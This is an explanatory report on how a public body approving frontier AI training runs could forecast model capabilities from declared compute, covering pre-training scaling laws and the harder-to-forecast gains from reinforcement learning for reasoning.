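# Approving frontier AI training runs when new training methods break compute-based forecasts

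## What does a reviewer learn from declared training compute?

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable current general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer makes one in a training run, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on producing a model. Several proposals for international control of AI would require developers to get permission for the largest runs. A developer (the applicant) would describe a planned run to a public body (the reviewer), which could allow the run, demand changes or refuse. Because the model would not exist yet, the reviewer could not test it and would have to judge from a forecast, which starts with the training compute the applicant declares.

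*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) outlines three stages of regulation. Developers would first notify their government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment with evidence of the expected capabilities, and eventually need approval for each run, as regulators already require for certain high-risk biology experiments and for rocket launches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers regard superhuman AI as an extinction risk. The treaty would require states to report every run above a set size before it starts, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. Inspectors for the United States and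 China, physically present at the facility, would have to approve the run in writing, and either side could withhold its consent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposed agreements and found that four require approval before training.

No international body does any of this today. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway called for a new institution under the United Nations, which Norway's prime minister likened to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Twenty-two political leaders endorsed the call. But it is not binding, creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, and the United States and China did not sign it. Two months later OpenAI's leaders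 were still asking laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to trigger duties such as notification and model evaluation, but it does not require developers to get a licence before a training run.

Proposals start from compute for practical reasons. Belfield concedes that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a developer can estimate compute before the run, the calculation takes little effort, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify the figure without seeing trade secrets.

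A reviewer who knows how many chips an applicant has and how long they will run can check the declared compute against the most those chips could perform. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Declaring 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP is equivalent to declaring about 3,100 A100s running at full speed for a week, or twice as many if they average half speed. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a strict version of this check, in which all large clusters of AI chips move into monitored data centres and monitoring hardware verifies that nobody uses them for a prohibited run.

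Such a check can establish how much arithmetic the applicant will do. What the arithmetic will produce is a separate question.

### The quantities behind the declared figure

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards attempts that score well. GPT-4 followed this usual sequence, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It first learned to predict text from the internet and licensed sources, and OpenAI then trained it on human feedback to make it more factual and better behaved. Inference is running the finished model, and inference compute is the computation each use consumes.

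For pre-training, a short formula gives the compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or word fragments the model trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to process a token, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this approximation with an itemised count for six model sizes and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

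Inference needs only the first two operations, about 2N FLOP per token. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, roughly one four-billionth of the compute used to train it.

Loss, or log-perplexity, is the model's average error in predicting held-out text, and lower is better. A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average). Loss depends heavily on the text, so it can be interpreted only if the text is known. Hoffmann and colleagues tested a single model on The Pile, a collection of English text and code, and measured a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on code and 1.111 on mathematics problems.

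A method's effective compute is the compute that a reference method would need to match its result. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can have the same effect as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a run of 10^24 FLOP gains a factor of five in this way, its effective compute is 5 × 10^24 FLOP relative to pre-training alone, but measuring chip use would reveal only the 10^24 FLOP.

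To decide from a FLOP count whether to approve a training run, the reviewer has to infer three things in order: how low the model's loss will be, which tasks a model with that loss can do, and whether a model that can do those tasks is dangerous.

### From compute to loss

The evidence is strongest here. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past runs, that relates compute, model size or data to a measured result. Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the final losses to this one:

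L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can predict the next word with certainty. The N term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by its limited training data.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, and the forecast loss is about 1.94. If an applicant asks for ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly, the model and dataset each grow by a factor of 3.16. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the forecast loss falls to about 1.86. The tenfold increase in compute would raise the typical probability of the right token from 14% to a little under 16%.

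Small differences in loss can go with clear differences in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model in the example to test their own forecast, and named it Chinchilla. They gave it the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, about 0.06 higher than for Chinchilla. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7% above Gopher.

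In this comparison, two applications declaring almost the same FLOP would have produced models that differ by most of what the formula gives for a tenfold increase in compute. A reviewer could not have told them apart from the total alone, so applicants have to declare N and D separately on the form. The reviewer also cannot assume that applicants will choose the most efficient split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the familiar rule of about 20 tokens per parameter optimises only for training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may well prefer a smaller model that costs less to run.

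The constants also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper and refitted the same formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, and the 2022 paper had rounded its printed exponents coarsely enough to bias the results. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the old ones implied about 70.

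The table applies both sets of constants to the two real models and to two larger runs that keep Chinchilla's proportions.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
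| A hundred times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two versions describe the same experiments and almost agree near the data. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, their forecasts of loss differ by about 0.07 (before rounding), roughly the reduction that the 2022 version predicts from the first tenfold increase in compute. The 2022 forecast is even slightly below 1.8172 (standard error 0.03), the lowest loss possible under the 2024 constants for a model of any size. A reviewer who relied on a single published fit would have had no warning of this disagreement.

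None of this overturns the relation between compute and loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the 2022 method and results of Hoffmann and colleagues against a range of perturbations and confirmed their advice on how to divide compute between model and data. But Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in the relation between compute and the best achievable loss, so projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones. Developers use pilot runs, which are small training runs, to forecast a large run with the same method. The curve can make these forecasts less accurate, especially when the pilot runs are much smaller than the target run.

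The best-known forecast from pilot runs is OpenAI's for GPT-4, published in 2023. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with the same methodology and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the big run began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. This is about as good as such evidence gets, but OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, compute or training method, so no outsider could have repeated the exercise, and a reviewer would have needed the pilot results.

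### From loss to task performance

Loss matters to the reviewer only as a guide to what the model will be able to do, and compute has predicted capabilities much less consistently than it has predicted loss.

OpenAI's forecasts of how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, are again encouraging. OpenAI based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered them before training ended. It found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law in compute. However, it left out the 15 hardest problems because the small models solved them too rarely for anyone to estimate a rate. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and GPT-4's results were close to the forecast on five groups but worse than forecast on the easiest. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 suddenly did well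 on a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which its earlier models had become worse with size. The method was least useful for the hardest problems and sudden reversals, which a reviewer concerned with safety would care about most.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how typical that success is, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported that task performance scales reliably. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly as loss fell, and after a simple transformation the trend was close enough to a straight line to extend. On some of the other 28, performance got worse as loss fell, or improved and then got worse. Some showed no trend, or so much noise that a trend was of little use. On others, performance stayed flat and then rose sharply, which the paper calls breakthrough scaling.

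Breakthrough scaling is the most worrying pattern for approval decisions, because an applicant could run pilots in good faith at five sizes, find no sign of an ability at any of them, and still train a larger model that has it.

Even a smooth curve may not hold in a different setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both studied with similar data. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell irregularly in one group's results but followed a smooth curve in the other's. The groups differed in details such as model architecture, the wording of the questions and the number of answer choices. The choice of held-out text used to measure loss can matter as much. With one text, models trained on dataset A seemed to improve faster on a task than models trained on dataset B, but with another text the order reversed. An applicant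 who is allowed to choose the text and the test format therefore has some control over the forecast.

Capabilities are hard to forecast partly because of how tests are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models place on the wrong answers. A larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% and still fail the question because one wrong answer has risen to 35%. Loss depends on the probability of the right answer, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this literature, finds that careful choice of metrics reduces the irregularity without removing it.

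Reviewers should not treat the 39% as a fixed rate. Lourie and colleagues drew on data from only two projects, which may share biases, and they say that better techniques could make such forecasts routine. Their 46 tasks are also ordinary academic tests, and nobody knows whether the share would be higher or lower for the abilities that worry governments, such as help with biological weapons. The study does establish that the burden of proof lies with the applicant. A reviewer has no reason to presume that a given ability follows a predictable curve, and should ask the applicant to show the curve for that ability in the applicant's own set-up.

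### From task performance to danger

A reviewer with a perfect forecast of task performance might know that the model will solve 90% of a set of programming problems, but not whether it could break into a hospital's network or whether anyone would use it to do so. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Some models trained with very high compute may pose little concern, while others trained with low compute may be dangerous. Scaling laws also leave out other influences on risk that Heim and Koessler point out: how many people use a model, how many malicious actors there are and what they can do, and how well society can absorb attacks and failures.

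Two of the main defenders of using training compute conclude that it should serve as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and should not on its own decide what a developer must do about the risk. A reviewer who approved or refused runs on the declared figure alone would be relying on it more than they think is justified.

The draft treaty deals with this difficulty by setting low limits on training, because Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capabilities. A technical body set up under the treaty would also have access to the code and data, could ask for copies of the model during training, and could order a pause if the model's behaviour looked worrying. Catching danger would then depend heavily on what this body saw during the run, and declared compute would mainly determine which runs it looked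 at.

### Three assumptions behind the forecast

Belfield assumes that scaling laws will continue to hold for the largest models. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less well motivated if those laws failed or if algorithms improved significantly. His assumption contains three more specific ones, and a reviewer can ask about each.

A forecast from small runs is reliable only if the large run uses the same method, as OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 did by design. An older disagreement shows how sensitive scaling laws are to method. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the model smaller as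 training proceeds, because Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all runs. If that setting can change the recommended size of a model severalfold, there is no reason to expect the laws' constants to hold for a new kind of training.

A compute-based forecast requires the training data to stay of the same kind. The best division of compute between model and data seems fairly robust to this. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text alone and on computer code alone, and the division hardly changed, provided that the model saw each document no more than once. The link between loss and capability is more sensitive to the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal pre-training loss have equal capability across changes in size, settings and even architecture, as long as the pre-training data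 are identical. If the data differ, models with the same loss may have different capabilities.

Finally, the declared figure has to include all the compute that matters. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after its training on human feedback, so a forecast based on pre-training missed little on those exams. A year later, Heim and Koessler still recommended counting pre-training compute alone, because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much and published scaling laws covered only pre-training. But their paper also cites post-training gains equivalent to increasing training compute five to twenty times. The Chinchilla formula predicts loss from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. It leaves out the compute another model uses to write those tokens and the compute the finished model uses for each answer, so an applicant could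 increase either a hundredfold without changing the forecast loss.

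## Can the gains from reinforcement learning be forecast from smaller runs?

The Chinchilla formula covers only pre-training. Since late 2024, much of the progress in frontier models has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way at scale. An applicant who plans to spend heavily on RL needs a second forecast, supported by separate evidence.

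### How the training works

The developer starts with a pre-trained model and a set of problems, usually in mathematics or programming, whose answers a computer can check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete set-up, developed mostly at Meta.

The training program first draws 48 problems and has the model write 16 attempts at each. The model picks every token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, so the attempts differ. Each attempt has a chain of thought of up to 12,288 tokens and a solution of up to 2,048 tokens.

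An automatic checker then compares the final answer with the known one and gives +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests. The checker does not grade the reasoning, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.

Next, the program compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is −0.5, so each right attempt is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. The program rescales these differences, then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. A cap limits how much any one token can contribute to the update. The program then draws new problems and starts again. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues repeated this cycle 7,400 times.

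If attempts that double-check a result or try a second method succeed more often, training makes those habits more common and the chains of thought grow, even though the score does not reward length. During training, the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained with RL straight after pre-training, grew from about 500 tokens to around 9,000. Longer answers also require more inference compute every time somebody uses the finished model.

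### What one FLOP of RL buys

In pre-training, the model gets a correction on every token, and each token uses about 6N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. In RL, the model first generates each token (2N FLOP) and then learns from it (6N FLOP). An attempt that uses all 14,336 allowed tokens therefore takes as much compute as pre-training on about 19,000 tokens, but it yields one right-or-wrong mark.

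How much the model learns from that mark depends on how good it already is. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same mark, none is better than average and the program has nothing to reinforce. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 times in 85% of cases. With a 50% chance, the 16 marks will be identical about once in 33,000 cases. RL compute that greatly improves a strong model can therefore be almost wasted on a weaker one. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. It overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

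How much the model learns per FLOP matters more, however. Most pre-training compute goes to predicting text that has no bearing on a given task, while RL rewards the model for solving the task itself. Adding pre-training and RL FLOPs gives the correct total compute, but that total no longer indicates what the model can do.

The amount of compute used in an RL run is also harder to check. Khatri and colleagues usually ran 80 chips at a time, 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the model. Generating attempts should account for a quarter of the work, by approximate operation counts, but it took four-fifths of the chips because a model writes one token after another, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Multiplying the number of chips by hours and top speed would therefore greatly overstate the FLOP in such a run. RL researchers often report GPU-hours instead (one chip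 running for one hour), which are comparable only between similar chips and similar software.

### Models that a compute total would have misjudged

When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, at different amounts of RL compute. Accuracy rose from about 33% to about 66% as compute increased a hundredfold, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The chart was good evidence that RL gains can be regular. But OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the runs were or compare them with pre-training.

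DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, implying about 2.7 million GPU-hours for pre-training. Under Heim and Koessler's rule of counting only pre-training, the compute declared for R1-Zero would have been less than 4% too low, but it would have left out the whole RL stage, which made it a reasoning model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that reasoning training improved performance on some benchmarks as much as using about ten times the pre-training compute would. If a model used 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and RL added 4%, as it did for R1-Zero, the declared total would be 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. A tenfold gain would make the model's effective compute 10^25 FLOP on those benchmarks. The factor of ten applies only to tests where reasoning helps, so a reviewer could not use it as a general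 correction to the declared total.

Epoch also concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was nevertheless the more capable model. The compute comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not published either total. If Epoch is right, a reviewer who ranked applications to train the two models by compute would have examined the weaker model more closely.

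RL's share of training compute has grown quickly since R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pre-training. Developers usually keep the split between the two confidential, so outsiders can only guess at it for the leading models of 2026. A reviewer would have to ask for the split on the application form.

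### Forecasting a run from its first half

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out whether RL gains follow a curve that can be extended. They held back 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of the 1,000 problems 16 times. To the resulting pass rates they fitted this formula:

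R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as training continues. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. The curve is a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. Each fit holds for one model and one set of training data.

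ScaleRL, their combination of training choices, followed such a curve closely. In the largest test, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours (leaving out the first 1,500, when progress is irregular) predicted the rest well and put the ceiling at 0.645. For Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repetitions of a smaller run gave ceilings within 0.02 of each other.

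The result depended on the choice of formula. The team fitted a power law, the usual formula for pre-training, to the same 1,500 to 50,000 hours. This fit predicted a ceiling of 1.0, so the model would eventually solve every problem, but the measured pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Starting the power-law fit at 5,000 hours lowered its predicted ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve gave 0.645 from either starting point.

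This is the best public evidence that RL for language models can be forecast, but the tests were easier than they sound. With the constants for the largest run (C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours and B = 1.70), the formula puts 93% of the total gain in the first 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% in the full 100,000. The second half of the run therefore tested the forecast on only about 5% of the gain. The forecast also covered only a twofold increase in compute, compared with a factor of 10,000 for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

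Such forecasts also come too late to inform approval. Khatri and colleagues forecast the end of a run from its early results, using the same model and data, so a reviewer would have the forecast only after approving the run and letting the applicant use half of the compute. To forecast the results before the run starts, the reviewer needs a law that connects small models with large ones. Khatri and colleagues list laws across model size, pre-training compute and RL data as future work. They found that ScaleRL stayed stable on Scout and that Scout's early results predicted its later ones, but they did not forecast Scout's ceiling from the smaller model's.

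### Methods that start slowly and finish higher

The ceiling matters most to anyone worried about what a model will eventually be able to do, and it varies with the training choices. The table gives the published constants for four ScaleRL runs. The last two columns, calculated from the formula, show how much of each run's total gain had come by 4,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Share of gain by 4,000 | Share of gain by 16,000 |
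|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 70% | 97% |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 15% | 66% |
| Longer chains of thought | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 12% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 48% | 90% |

A pilot run of 4,000 hours would have made larger batches (more attempts for each update) look like a poor choice. By then the standard run had made most of its gain and the larger-batch run had made very little, but the larger-batch run ended with better performance. Runs with longer chains of thought showed the same pattern. Khatri and colleagues warn developers against picking a method by its early lead. Reviewers face the opposite risk, because an applicant may honestly report unimpressive pilot results for a method with an unusually high ceiling.

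Some methods fail outright after a promising start. The team's first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000. In both cases the model had begun to write chains of thought that exceeded the length limit, and the program cut them off. In runs with the standard batch size, training typically broke down once 10% to 15% of attempts were being cut off, and performance did not recover without intervention. In the standard-size ScaleRL runs, the share cut off stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. An applicant could easily report this share, and it would help a reviewer judge whether a fitted curve will probably hold for the rest of the run.

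It is harder to say which ingredient sets the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues took the ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Yet some of those choices had changed the ceiling considerably when the team added them to an earlier recipe. Because the effect of each training choice depends on the others, a scaling record applies to a method as a whole, and it may no longer apply if the applicant has changed two settings since the pilot runs.

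The forecasts also concern problems held back from the collection the model trained on. Khatri and colleagues observed that the pass rate on these problems generally moved with results on separate tests, but in runs with small batches the pass rate kept rising while the test results stalled. They left a full study of the relationship to others.

### Two curves through the same points

Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, took up this question in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. In a second run they added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued both runs to step 350, by which point each had used nearly twice as much compute as in the first 200 steps.

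Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. This law is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and has no ceiling. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added programming problems flattened, and the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better, while the straight line overestimated it by a growing margin. There was only one run of each kind, so part of the difference may be chance. Even so, a reviewer could not have told from the first 200 steps which law to use.

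They also offer an explanation for the resemblance, based on a mathematical model in which RL mostly changes how often a language model chooses a strategy that works. Over a short stretch of training, while the probability of choosing well changes only a little, both laws approximate the change closely, and the error shrinks with the square of the distance covered. Their proof shows why either law can fit pilot results, but it doesn't guarantee that either will hold at compute far beyond that used in the pilots.

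Suppose an applicant reports the percentage of test problems solved in pilot runs of 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours. One analyst fits the straight line 20 + 15·log₁₀(C), where C is compute in thousands of GPU-hours. Another fits 50/(1 + 1.5/C^0.544), an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 50%.

| Compute (thousand GPU-hours) | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 27.4% |
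| 10 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 20 | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 44.5% |
| 1,000 | 65.0% | 48.3% |

The two forecasts differ by less than 0.3 percentage points throughout the pilot range. A test of 1,000 problems with one attempt at each has a sampling error of about 1.4 points at these scores, which is too large to distinguish the forecasts using the pilots. Extending the pilots to 20,000 GPU-hours, the same doubling as in the Berkeley study, would still leave the forecasts less than one point apart, but at a million GPU-hours they are almost 17 points apart.

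Suppose the reviewer has decided that a model solving 60% of these problems needs much stronger safeguards. The model reaches that level at about 460,000 GPU-hours if the straight line is right, and never reaches it if the S-shaped curve is right. An applicant could honestly submit the S-shaped forecast, with an excellent fit to every data point. A cautious reviewer would use the higher forecast until the applicant's own results had visibly flattened, accepting that some of the safeguards required this way will turn out to be unnecessary.

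### Skills the training did not target

Forecasts for both Berkeley runs were most reliable on mathematics and less stable on programming and planning. Individual tests were more erratic than the average over several. A fitted ceiling can also depend heavily on the unit used to measure compute. For the run that included programming problems, Cheng and colleagues used the same scores to estimate the ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, at 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. On the 2024 AIME problems, the same change of unit moved the ceiling only from 46.6% to 45.8%.

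For the run trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 100%, although the model had only improved from 29.4% to 35.3% by step 200. Its scores had not begun to level off, so the data contained almost no information about where they would stop rising. Cheng and colleagues say that the midpoint of one such fit should be treated as weakly identified, and the same caution applies to its ceiling.

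On tasks less similar to the training problems, even the direction of change was hard to predict. The team trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems as Qwen. Success on a test of software tool use rose from 43.3% to 52.6% for Gemma but fell from 30.9% to 22.7% for Qwen. In one case, the trained Qwen model made the right request to a tool but then invented further exchanges with it, and so failed a task it had solved before training.

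Two of the tests measured whether the model refuses harmful requests. After RL on mathematics, Qwen's score fell from 29.4% to 21.0% on one and from 74.0% to 66.3% on the other. Gemma's fell by one to two points on both. None of the training problems involved harmful requests. These declines may matter more to a safety review than the gains in mathematics, and a forecast of the pass rate on mathematics problems would not have revealed them.

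A reviewer might be able to set an upper limit on the gains from RL before it begins, by giving the pre-trained model very many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. This would work if RL only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, which some of the Berkeley results seem to support. RL raised Qwen's success rate in a single attempt at the 2024 AIME problems from 16% to 33%, but the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. The drop was two problems out of 30, both of which the original model had solved only one to three times.

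The limit did not hold on BoxNet, a task on which the original Qwen model rarely succeeded. The model solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts before RL, 51% after RL on mathematics, and 67% after RL on mathematics and programming. Cheng and colleagues propose that RL can produce such a gain without creating a new strategy, by making a very rare one common enough to appear in the sample. Even so, a reviewer would have set the limit too low. Testing the pre-trained model with many attempts can show that it already has an ability, but failure in such a test does not rule out a large gain from RL.

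### What happens in other environments

Mathematics problems are an unusually simple setting for RL because each has one answer and the model is graded immediately. Developers increasingly train models on longer tasks, in which a model takes many actions and success depends on all of them. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks at Google DeepMind in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used a single well-established algorithm to train small programs to play Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically.

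Average score, the usual measure of success in a game, was a poor basis for forecasts. In Craftax it did not follow the fitted law even within the range of the pilot runs, because the points a game awards need not rise in proportion to what the program has learned. The team therefore used Elo ratings, the measure of relative strength used in chess. They had every trained program play the same 1,024 levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated the ratings from the wins.

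Elo ratings rose steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues fitted a scaling law to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and used it to forecast runs of 10^18 and 10^19. At 10^18, the forecast was 41 Elo points too high for Starpilot and 45 too low for Craftax. At 10^19, a hundred times the largest compute in the fit, it was about 80 points too high for both. An 80-point advantage means winning 61% of games instead of 50%. The 10^19 forecast extrapolates much further than the ones for language models, and it is based on separate smaller runs, as an approval system would require.

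However, an Elo rating only compares programs with each other. Zheng and colleagues point out that it has no direct connection to the task. A reviewer could learn from the rating that the planned model would beat the last one on 61% of levels, but not whether it could do any particular task.

They also found that in Craftax, the larger of two models was better at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. They conjecture that the models were replacing one skill with another. Early in training, the models earned points by fighting enemies. Later they learned to enter a dungeon, which was worth more, and stopped fighting because they no longer needed to. Replacing a skill takes no extra capacity, so the smaller model gained more from the additional practice it could get with the same compute. Success rates for the two skills changed as this explanation predicts.

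If the explanation is right, the reversal came from the rules of the game and the way the algorithm learns, and a different game would have different reversals or none. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. They tested one algorithm on models far smaller than any frontier system, so RL for language models may behave differently. Still, their result shows that a smooth trend over several orders of magnitude can contain a stretch where small pilot runs give the wrong direction for the trend. It also gives a reviewer grounds to ask for pilot runs in the environments the applicant intends to use, since results on mathematics are weak evidence about an RL environment with a different reward structure.

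### Does RL become too expensive to matter?

Sceptics of RL argue that reviewers have less to worry about, because RL improves models so slowly as compute grows that developers will soon be unable to afford much more of it. They start from OpenAI's charts. On the o1 chart, the AIME score rose from 33% to 66% when RL compute increased 100-fold. On a later chart for o1 and o3, which used another version of the exam, the score rose from about 26% to 88% when RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

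The early increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL started so small. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, multiplying RL by ten raises the total to 5.5 times what it was. The sceptics estimate that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute, which no developer could supply.

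The cost arithmetic is sound, but the figure of a million depends on rough conversions. It assumes that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute produces the same gain as a thousandfold increase in inference compute, and that RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute to produce the same gain. The second assumption comes from the slopes of a few charts, mostly from one company and one kind of exam. A modest error in either the RL or the inference slope changes the result by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

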